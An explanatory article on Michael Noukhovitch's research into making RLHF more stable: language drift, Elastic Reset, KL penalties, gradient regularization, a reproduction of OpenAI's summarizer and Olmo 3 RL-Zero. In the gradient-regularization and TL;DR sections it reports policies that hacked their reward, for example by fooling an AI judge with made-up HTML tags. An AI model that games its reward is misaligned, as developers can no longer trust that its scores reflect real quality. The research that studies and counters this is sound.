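# Michael Noukhovitch's research on making RLHF more efficient and stable

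## Who Noukhovitch is and the problem he works on

Michael Noukhovitch is a computer scientist who studies how to train language models with reinforcement learning. He is a PhD candidate at Mila, an artificial intelligence research institute in Montreal, and at the Université de Montréal, where Aaron Courville supervises him. Much of his recent work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a model that continues text into one that answers people in the way they prefer. He has worked on two practical weaknesses of RLHF: the model can lose fluency or ability while its training score goes up, and the usual way of running it leaves expensive processors idle.

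### Career

Noukhovitch earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering at the University of Waterloo in 2017 and finished his master's in Montreal in 2019. His early research was on emergent communication, a field in which neural networks develop their own signals to complete a task. Most work in the field gives the networks a common goal. In his thesis and a 2021 conference paper with Travis LaCroix, Angeliki Lazaridou and Courville, Noukhovitch studied what happens when the networks compete instead.

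Noukhovitch's website lists three research positions that bear on his later papers. He interned at Meta AI with Douwe Kiela, working on fine-tuning language models for translation and interaction. He was a visiting researcher at ServiceNow Research with Issam Laradji, where he worked partly on making RLHF more robust. He also interned with Nathan Lambert at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, working on reinforcement learning for the open Olmo 3 models. In addition, he contributes code to TRL, Hugging Face's open-source RLHF library, and has corrected its implementations of standard algorithms.

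The website still described him as a PhD candidate in June 2026. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives his affiliations as Mila and the Université de Montréal. Mila's profile page, *Michael Noukhovitch*, lists AI alignment, natural language processing and reinforcement learning among his research topics.

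### How RLHF works

A language model that has only been pretrained can only predict the next word of a text. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two models' completions of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further with RLHF and other methods, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

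RLHF turns the first kind of model into the second in three steps. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers word by word. This produces the SFT model. OpenAI used about 10,000 examples in this step for InstructGPT, whose recipe others followed.

Next come the comparisons. The SFT model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 0 depends only on the difference between their scores:

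P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win the comparison. A one-point lead gives a response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it about a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert points out that this is far from textbook reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves through an environment. Here a whole answer counts as one action, earns one reward at the end, and has no influence on which prompt comes next.

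The simplest algorithm for the purpose is REINFORCE. It raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in proportion to the answer's reward minus a baseline, which stands for the reward one would have expected anyway. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less so. Three further training objectives matter for Noukhovitch's later experiments:

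- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward to come, and limits how far a single update can move the policy.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the best one has a baseline of 1.67 and an advantage of 1.33.
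- Online DPO (direct preference optimization) samples a pair of answers, lets the reward model decide which is better, and widens the gap in probability between the two, measured against a reference model.

These algorithms also differ in how well they work with stale data. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from another policy, such as the same model a few updates earlier. Standard RLHF is on-policy, so it has to alternate between generation and learning. The opposite extreme is to learn from a fixed set of answers, which takes less compute but, according to the abstracts on Mila's page, performs worse. Noukhovitch's Asynchronous RLHF falls between the two because it learns from new answers generated by a slightly outdated policy.

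RLHF is now only part of what developers do after pretraining. Lambert describes it as one of three components, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

A reward model approximates human judgement, which it learns from comparisons of one particular model's answers. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike any in those comparisons, and their scores can be badly wrong. Optimization then pushes the policy towards answers that score too highly. Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without any improvement in what the reward was meant to measure. Drift is a broader term for the policy's movement away from its starting point, which can reduce its fluency or ability. The two often occur together, but a model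 can drift harmlessly, for instance by taking on the tone that annotators like.

The standard defence is to charge the policy for moving away. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, write the penalised reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how different their output probabilities are. The KL penalty is named after it.

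Suppose that β is 0.1 and the policy can give two answers to a prompt. Answer A scores 2.0, and training has made it eight times as probable as it was under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08, so the deduction is 0.21 and the penalised reward is 1.79. Answer B scores 1.9 and its probability has not changed, so it keeps the full 1.9 and ranks above A. With β at 0.02, the deduction for A falls to 0.04, and A ranks higher with 1.96. β therefore determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model.

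The formula does not distinguish good departures from bad ones. An answer that became more probable because it is clearer gets the same penalty as one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Some recent teams have dropped it where a fixed rule computes the reward, but dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward grows with drift, but that some methods gain more reward per unit of drift than others. If that is right, a better method could get the same reward with less drift, and so less damage, which is what Noukhovitch's work on drift tries to achieve.

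### The Translation Game

Damage to a chatbot's language is hard to measure because a question has no single correct answer to compare with. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, avoided this problem by using a translation game between two models. The first translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both are pretrained on transcripts of TED talks until they are competent translators. They then train together on image captions for which they get only the French and the German.

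The second model learns from the correct German sentence by supervised training. The first learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the second model assigns to the correct German. This objective doesn't require the intermediate text to be English, so any code the two models share will work if it leads to the correct German. The first model corresponds to the policy in RLHF and the second to the reward model, except that the second keeps learning during the game.

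The captions also exist in English, so the researchers could hold the English versions back and use them to check the middle step. They scored both the English messages and the German translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. After joint training, the German score had risen from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score had fallen from 27.18 to 12.38. Lee and colleagues had also capped the length of the English messages, because the first model otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

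In one control run, they froze the first model and trained only the second, and the German score reached 22.37 with no loss of English. Training the first model as well added only about two points to the German score and lowered the English score by nearly fifteen.

Lee and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a bonus for text to which a separate language model assigned high probability. It brought the English score back up to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on that model's training data. But a model could earn this bonus with fluent text that had the wrong meaning. They gave the example of a model that should report two elephants and a lion but instead sends "democracy is a political system". They therefore added a second bonus for messages that matched the picture the caption described, which raised the English score to as much as 26.24 and slightly improved the German.

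### The 2022 workshop paper

Noukhovitch started working on this benchmark while at ServiceNow. For *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the game and ran each method for 40,000 steps with five random seeds. Kiela, who had helped design the game, was a co-author.

Their own method also uses a KL divergence, but measures it from an EMA model instead of the starting model. The EMA model is a copy of the French-to-English model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the weights during training. After every step, the copy's weights θ̄ become (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄, where θ is the current weights and η is a number just below one. With η at 0.99, the copy moves one hundredth of the way towards the current model at each step. An extra term in the training loss penalises the current model for differing from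 the copy in its word probabilities. Because the copy lags behind the current model, the penalty holds back sudden changes more than slow ones. This fits their view of drift as a problem of noisy optimization.

| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 32.6 | 18.0 | |
| First model frozen | 32.6 | 25.1 | +7.1 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 30.0 | 30.3 | +9.7 |
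| With a language-model bonus | 31.5 | 30.2 | +11.1 |
| With continued training on the original translation data | 32.9 | 28.5 | +10.8 |
| Seeded Iterated Learning | 27.7 | 24.3 | +1.4 |
| With a KL penalty towards the EMA model | 32.6 | 29.8 | +11.8 |

Plain REINFORCE did surprisingly well. It reached the highest German score and lost only 2.6 points in English, whereas Lee and colleagues had seen a loss of almost 15. The absolute scores in the two papers are not comparable, since the 2022 team used a different BLEU script and better pretrained models, but a change of script seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect the difference comes from when training stopped. In the earlier experiments, training continued after the German score levelled off, so the later updates added drift without improving that score. For their own experiments, they chose learning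 rates so that every method would peak at around 40,000 steps.

On that reading, how severe drift is depends a good deal on when training stops. The results in their next paper, Elastic Reset, fit this. After 50,000 updates with a larger Transformer network, plain REINFORCE scored 6.7 points lower in English than the frozen model. Other settings had changed too, so the longer run may not be the only cause.

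The EMA penalty preserved the full English score but scored half a point lower on German than plain REINFORCE. Adding the English and German scores with equal weight puts it 0.7 points ahead of the language-model bonus. That margin is small, and the bonus has a strength setting that trades one score against the other. The authors found a similar ranking when they repeated the experiment with Transformers instead of the older recurrent networks.

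The comparison with Seeded Iterated Learning is less certain. This method, which Courville and another co-author, Florian Strub, helped devise, repeatedly trains fresh "student" copies to imitate the models that have played the game. Its developers originally reported a combined gain of 12.6 points with no drift, more than the EMA penalty achieved. Noukhovitch's team worked with them for months but could not reproduce the gain in their own setup. The EMA penalty therefore beat every method the team ran themselves, but it has not been shown to beat the best published result.

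The authors also considered which of the two models needs to keep its English. Earlier work had tested only the first model, the sender, but someone building a flight-booking system needs a receiver that still understands ordinary English after training. The authors therefore gave the English-to-German model real English captions and scored its German. The model hardly drifted under any method. After plain REINFORCE, it did as well as with the EMA penalty and better than when the sender had stayed frozen. They took this as a reason to revive the joint training of dialogue systems, which researchers had largely abandoned. The result is less encouraging for RLHF, where people read what the policy writes, so the sender has to keep its English.

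## Elastic Reset and later work against reward hacking

The 2022 penalty slowed the policy's drift from its recent past but did not reverse drift that had already built up. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch presented at NeurIPS 2023 with Lavoie, Strub and Courville, periodically resets the policy to the same kind of EMA model.

### How Elastic Reset works

The policy and the EMA model both begin as copies of the initial model, whose weights are θ₀. Training then follows three rules:

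1. After every update, the EMA model moves a fraction 1 − η of the way towards the policy, as in the 2022 method.
2. After every n updates, the policy takes over the EMA model's weights.
3. The EMA model then goes back to θ₀, and the cycle starts again.

In algorithms with a value function, the reset leaves the value network's weights unchanged. The policy loses some reward at each reset, but Noukhovitch and colleagues found that it recovers quickly, which they attribute to the EMA. A policy reset to θ₀ would have to relearn everything.

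The obvious alternative is a stronger KL penalty. Its drawback is that it changes what the policy is trying to achieve. Ackermann and colleagues restate a known result about the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 favours the higher-scoring answer by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β at 1, the factor is only 2.7. Elastic Reset doesn't change the training objective, so it doesn't limit the preference for higher-scoring answers in this way, but the developer has to choose η and n.

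### Plotting reward against drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues also argued that the usual test scores are a poor way to compare such methods. A run that stops later or uses a smaller β will often show more reward and more drift, but a table of final rewards leaves out the drift. They therefore drew a Pareto frontier graph for each method, plotting reward against drift throughout training. A method whose curve lies above another's everywhere achieves more reward at every level of drift. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much drift the developer will accept.

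The graph removes the need to pick a stopping point, a choice that mattered a lot in the earlier translation experiments. But the graph is only as good as its measure of drift, and each of the paper's experiments needed its own measure.

### The three experiments

The first experiment was the Translation Game, with five random seeds per method. A higher English score again means less drift.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU |
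|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Multitask training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than REINFORCE on German but matched the frozen model on English. It beat the closest competitor, multitask training, on both scores. Multitask training mixes the original translation data into the game, while Elastic Reset does not need that data during training.

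The second experiment is much less convincing. The team trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment score as the reward. They measured drift by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32, against 0.596 and 33.45 for PPO. Elastic Reset did better on both measures, but the reported errors overlap, so the final scores alone do not establish an advantage.

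The last experiment came closest to real RLHF. The team trained LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to answer technical questions from the StackExchange websites. They report that Elastic Reset produced a more capable and better aligned chatbot.

### What happens at a reset

With the settings used in the Translation Game, each reset moves the policy to an average of its own very recent weights, all from a model that has already trained for thousands of steps. Mixing some of the initial model back into the policy therefore can't explain the result, though it is the natural explanation. η was 0.99, and the resets came 23,000 steps apart. If the EMA model updates at every step, the initial model's share of the average at a reset is 0.99 to the power of 23,000, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The last 100 steps account for 63 percent of the average and the last 500 for more than 99 percent.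 Returning the EMA model to θ₀ also has almost no effect, because θ₀'s share of the average becomes negligible long before the next reset.

Averaging could still help by removing noise, which the team had earlier blamed for drift. If each weight jittered around a good value, independently at every step, an average with η at 0.99 would shrink the jitter by a factor of about 14. But real training steps build on one another, and an average over a few hundred steps can't undo a movement that took 20,000 steps. Noise removal can explain a full recovery of English only if most of the damage was recent jitter.

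Alternatively, the average may have been slower in practice than the stated settings imply. With η at 0.9999, or with η at 0.99 and one EMA update every 100 steps, the initial model would still make up about 10 percent of the average after 23,000 steps. Elastic Reset would then return the policy partway to the initial model. Both explanations are consistent with the arithmetic. A direct test would measure English just before and just after a reset, once with the EMA model restarted from θ₀ and once with it restarted from the current policy. If the two runs behaved alike, the initial model would not be contributing to the effect.

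### Later uses of resets

Resets have since become more common in language-model training, though most later methods reset a different component than Elastic Reset does. The best known is ProRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 for long training runs on reasoning tasks. It periodically replaces the reference model of the KL penalty with a recent snapshot of the policy, leaving the policy itself unchanged, and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024 and updated since, explains that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same technique and keeps the penalty throughout, because it steadies training and preserves variety in the answers.

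Elastic Reset moves the policy back towards earlier weights, whereas a reference reset leaves the policy where it has drifted and measures the penalty from that new position.

Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an EMA of the policy as the reference, so the reference moves gradually instead of in sudden jumps. The 2022 workshop paper used the same kind of reference in the Translation Game. For small distances, the pull of a KL penalty is roughly proportional to the gap between the policy's weights and the reference's. A fixed reference therefore pulls harder the further the policy has moved in total. An EMA with η = 0.99 trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 steps, so its pull depends on how fast the policy is moving.

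*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) does reset the policy's own weights, but to restore its capacity to learn. The method reuses each batch of answers many times, which can make a network overfit to early data and lose that capacity. Courville co-authored a 2022 paper on the same problem in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closest to testing a return to the starting model. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons after each round of training, train a new reward model on them and then train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. They began each round from the SFT model, the latest policy, or an interpolation between the previous round's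 starting and final weights.

Restarting from the SFT model was the robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. The other two choices often failed to recover from reward hacking in an early round. This is a warning for any method that resets the policy only partway to its starting point. Unlike in Elastic Reset, however, the reward model here changes between rounds, so a policy that continues from the previous round keeps behavior it learned from a reward model no longer in use.

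### Why moving the reference might help

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and their co-authors instead proposed that reference resets help because they lead the policy to settle in regions where the reward model is more accurate.

They tested reference resets on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with a gold reward model supplying the preferences. They trained with a variant of GRPO, which resembles RLOO but uses the average reward of the whole group of answers as the baseline. Summaries from Pythia 1B, a small open model, beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time with resets every 200 steps, compared with 62.2 percent with a fixed KL penalty. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, while the fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, did not gain.

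In theory, resets are equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each reset multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds with strength β should end where a single round with strength β/k would. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a single run at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar scores from the reward model, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Lowering β step by step during training also helped, though less than resets. This counts against the ProRL explanation in RLHF, but it may still be right for reasoning tasks, where it originated.

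To see what resets change, the team tracked gradient size, the sharpness of the policy's position, and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers during training. They estimated sharpness by randomly perturbing the weights 32 times and recording the largest fall in reward. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, all three measures fell together. On its own, this is weak evidence of cause and effect, because anything else that changes late in a cycle would show the same pattern.

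### The argument for flat optima

The theoretical case starts from pairs of similar answers. Suppose that the true reward changes only gradually from one answer to the next. If the reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy that sits on a sharp peak of the reward model produces many such pairs. Under some assumptions, Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers exceeds the best possible loss by at least

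2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

P is the probability that two sampled answers lie within a distance δ of each other but receive scores more than K apart. L is the most that the true reward can change per unit of distance. If K is 3 and Lδ is 0.5, the reward model gives one answer in such a pair at least a 95 percent chance of winning, while that answer's true chance is at most 62 percent. If one pair in ten is like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

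The argument then connects sharpness in the answers to sharpness in the weights. If small changes to the weights barely reduce the reward, then small changes to the answers barely reduce it either, so the upper bound on P is lower. Penalizing the size of the gradient is well known to steer training towards such flat regions.

The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, drawn from a bell curve around an average answer. Text doesn't fit this description, and the authors acknowledge that distance between texts is hard to define. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the assumption that the true reward changes gradually is also doubtful. The theory is therefore more a motivation for the method than a guarantee about language models.

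### Gradient regularization in practice

Gradient regularization maximizes the expected reward minus γ times the squared length of the policy's gradient. Computing the exact gradient of that penalty is expensive, so the team used an approximation. They first compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss at the current weights θ. They then compute a second gradient, g₂, at θ + εg₁, which is a slightly worse policy nearby. The update follows

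g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁) / ε

On a sharp peak, the gradient changes quickly over a short distance, so the second term is large. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, which reduces the formula to g₂, apart from some clipping of large gradients. The policy is therefore updated with the gradient computed at a slightly worse neighbouring policy.

The extra computation takes little time because both gradients use the same sampled answers. In one experiment, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

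The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 models. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the figures below are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they are test accuracies. The team compared two ways to grade answers on GSM8K, a fixed rule and a small language model.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, 3B model | GSM8K with a rule, 1.5B model | GSM8K with an AI judge, 1.5B model |
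|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The last column shows the most dramatic reward hacking, with the judge giving high scores to wrong answers even though it was given the correct solution. In the researchers' runs with a 0.5B policy, the policy added unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags to fool the judge, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. Gradient regularization raised this policy's accuracy to 41.0 percent, compared with 24.2 percent with a KL penalty. It also allowed a 1.5B judge to match the results of a 4B judge in about the same total training time.

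The team describes a milder form of hacking on MATH, a harder set of problems with a rule-based reward. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent after step 250, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose by about a percentage point. With regularization, both groups improved. These changes are small, and getting worse on hard questions is arguably a failure to learn rather than exploitation of a faulty reward.

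### How strong the evidence is

The experiments that varied γ support the theory most directly. In the TL;DR setup, stronger regularization lowered the reward model's error on the policy's answers, sometimes below its level at the start of training. Neither the KL penalty nor reference resets did that. Because the researchers set γ themselves, these results are better evidence of cause than the parallel curves in the reset experiment.

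The comparison with the KL penalty is less even than it looks in the table. In the mathematics experiments, the team reused a β value from the RLHF runs without tuning it. They did not tune γ either, but they did choose the learning rate for gradient regularization from two values. A well-tuned KL penalty might close part of the gap.

Reference resets also remain competitive with gradient regularization. When the team repeated the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline three times with the 1.5B model, gradient regularization won twice, but resets won by 42.4 to 40.2 percent in the run with the most accurate reward model. On TL;DR, gradient regularization appears only in tests of design choices, not in the main results. Those tests used Pythia 1B with one random seed each, and its best win rate was 58.4 percent. Resets scored 20 points higher with the same model and task, although the lengths of the runs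 may differ. The experiments did not include Elastic Reset, so how it compares with either method is unknown.

Unlike the KL penalty, gradient regularization lets the policy move anywhere the reward is flat, which is a problem if the reward model is wrong over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could then encourage reward hacking, and that a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case, but a steady preference for longer answers might be one, because two answers of similar length would get similar scores even if both were far too long. Wolf and colleagues list length bias among the commonly reported faults of reward models.

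## Reproducible baselines: the TL;DR study and Olmo 3 RL-Zero

The evidence for Elastic Reset and gradient regularization comes from comparisons with baselines, and a baseline can be weak for reasons unrelated to the method being tested. For example, plain REINFORCE damaged the English far more in Lee and colleagues' Translation Game than in the 2022 workshop paper. A method that gained ten points in the first setup would have had little to fix in the second. In RLVR, a higher score after training may also come from recall instead of better reasoning if the model's pretraining data included the test questions and their answers.

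Noukhovitch helped produce an open-code reproduction of OpenAI's RLHF results on summarization. He later led Olmo 3 RL-Zero, an RLVR benchmark whose training data is public from pretraining onwards.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In 2020, OpenAI used such posts to show that RLHF improves a model's summaries and that larger models do better. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's whole pipeline and released the code, models and training logs. They chose summarization over general instruction-following because summaries are quick to generate and easier to judge. The title refers to a blog post by Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which examined OpenAI's first RLHF code,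 from 2019.

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 116,722 posts with human-written summaries for supervised fine-tuning and trained the reward models on 92,858 human comparisons. PPO then ran for a million generated summaries, or about 8.6 passes over the posts, with β at 0.05. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage, but Huang's team used the same one throughout. They also repeated the training with four random seeds and kept the failed runs in their analysis. For evaluation, GPT-3.5 compared each model's summary with the human-written one.

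Shengyi Huang led the project. Noukhovitch helped discuss and check the early design choices and results, and led the analysis of whether the reward models' confidence matched their accuracy.

### Details that can break a run

The paper lists 25 implementation details, several of which concern how a summary ends. A language model stops by producing a special end-of-sequence token. Training code also needs a padding token to make the texts in a batch the same length, and it commonly reuses the end-of-sequence token for this. Because the code excludes padding from the training loss, it then excludes the real end-of-sequence token too, so the model never learns to stop and often continues past the end of the summary. Using a separate padding token fixes this problem.

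The end token matters again during PPO, because the reward model learns a meaningful score only at that position. In one example, the scores inside a summary fell as low as −7.04, while the score at the end token was 0.65. A summary that reaches the 53-token limit without an end token therefore has no valid score. The team gave every such summary a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages summaries that run past the limit.

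That fixed reward only works as a penalty if ordinary summaries score higher. Reward model training doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. If a typical good summary scored −4, the policy would gain three points by never finishing. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero, but individual summaries can still score below the fixed reward. In two of the paper's examples, the 6.9B reward model scored finished summaries from the 1B SFT model at −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward.

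The team disabled dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, because it makes two passes through the same weights give different probabilities. PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and clips this ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. Before the first update, the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout, a token might have a probability of 0.30 in one pass and 0.21 in the next, giving a ratio of 0.7, which is outside the limits before the policy has learned anything. The same randomness makes the estimate of the KL penalty unreliable.

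The evidence for these three details is mostly the reasoning above and OpenAI's own practice. But the team did directly test reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Policies trained with whitening won fewer comparisons, but they also wrote shorter summaries. At matched lengths, policies trained with and without whitening performed about equally, so win rates alone would have wrongly suggested that whitening makes summaries worse.

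### What the reproduction found

Larger models did better at every stage. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released, although they have at least twice as many parameters. The reward models improved with size as well:

| Reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
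|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

In Noukhovitch's part of the analysis, accuracy rose with the gap between two scores, as expected, but did not match the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. One likely reason is that the validation data is much more varied, with comparisons covering 241 pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, compared with 47 in the training data.

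Two of the 1B runs clearly show reward hacking. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, so the KL penalty at β = 0.05 subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward. They still ended with a higher penalised reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. The policy had begun to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The 1B reward model's poor agreement with GPT-3.5 may partly explain this, but the failure also shows why a baseline needs more than one random seed.

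Length complicates the main result too. PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT summaries, and win rates rose with length, either because GPT-3.5 is biased toward long summaries or because longer summaries are better. But PPO beat SFT alone at every length. The study is therefore good evidence that the open pipeline reproduces OpenAI's trend on this task, but weaker evidence about what people prefer, because a model judged the summaries.

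Other researchers can now start from a working PPO baseline instead of writing their own. Noukhovitch's corrections to PPO and GRPO in the TRL library serve the same purpose, since an error in a shared library can weaken the baseline in every paper that relies on it. TL;DR has remained a test bed for Noukhovitch's work, including Asynchronous RLHF and the 2026 experiments on reference resets.

### Reinforcement learning from a base model

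Olmo 3 RL-Zero, released in November 2025, uses verifiable rewards instead of learned ones. For a mathematics problem, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Olmo 3 RL-Zero follows DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which popularized applying reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Zero models trained from the 7B base model on mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat and a mixture of all four. The rewards are verifiable except for chat, where another language model grades the answers.

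Noukhovitch writes on his website that he led the RL-Zero effort and helped build the training infrastructure. The Olmo 3 report names him as a core contributor in the groups for post-training methods and for mid- and post-training data, but does not list individual contributions to RL-Zero. The wider team, which also included Huang, produced the base model and the tools for cleaning its data.

For each update, the policy generated eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and each prompt's average reward served as the baseline, as in GRPO. The team did not use a KL penalty. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The team therefore used active sampling, which discards such prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. In a test on mathematics, this made the training loss much steadier.

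### How contamination misleads

Most RLVR research had used models such as Qwen 2.5, whose developers publish the weights but not the pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization by giving models the first 60 percent of each problem in the popular MATH-500 benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark newer than both models, neither completed any problems.

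They then trained the Qwen model with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized, only correct rewards reliably improved its performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve leaked answers.

The same experiments showed that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in the official chat format, which makes that score a weak baseline. A researcher who starts from it can report a large gain from reinforcement learning even though the policy has mostly learned to handle the format. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar effect with Olmo 3, so they wrote simple prompts for RL-Zero and removed special formatting from the test questions.

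With open pretraining data, researchers can search for leaked questions directly instead of inferring leaks from a model's behavior. The European Open Source AI Index entry on *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code* lists both the base model's pretraining data and the dataset used for the final model as public.

### Filtering the data

The math problems for RL-Zero came from four public collections. The team removed duplicates and non-English problems from one of them, DAPO Math. They grouped the problems in the other three by meaning and kept one from each group. They also removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the test sets, and those that the base model solved in all eight attempts. This left 13,314 problems.

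The team's standard procedure for finding overlaps in post-training data compares sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). It flags a match when at least half of the sequences in a test question also appear in a training example. A separate tool for the base model's data gives rare sequences more weight and can match text despite small edits. Both methods depend on shared wording, so they could miss a thoroughly rephrased question.

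The search found serious leaks in midtraining, the stage after pretraining in which the base model is trained on more selective data. Some existing datasets contained complete validation or test sets. The team trained two otherwise matched models, one on the original data and one on the cleaned data. Cleaning substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the Minerva mathematics problems. But finding a leak does not show that it raised the score. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on cleaned data did better on it, possibly because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

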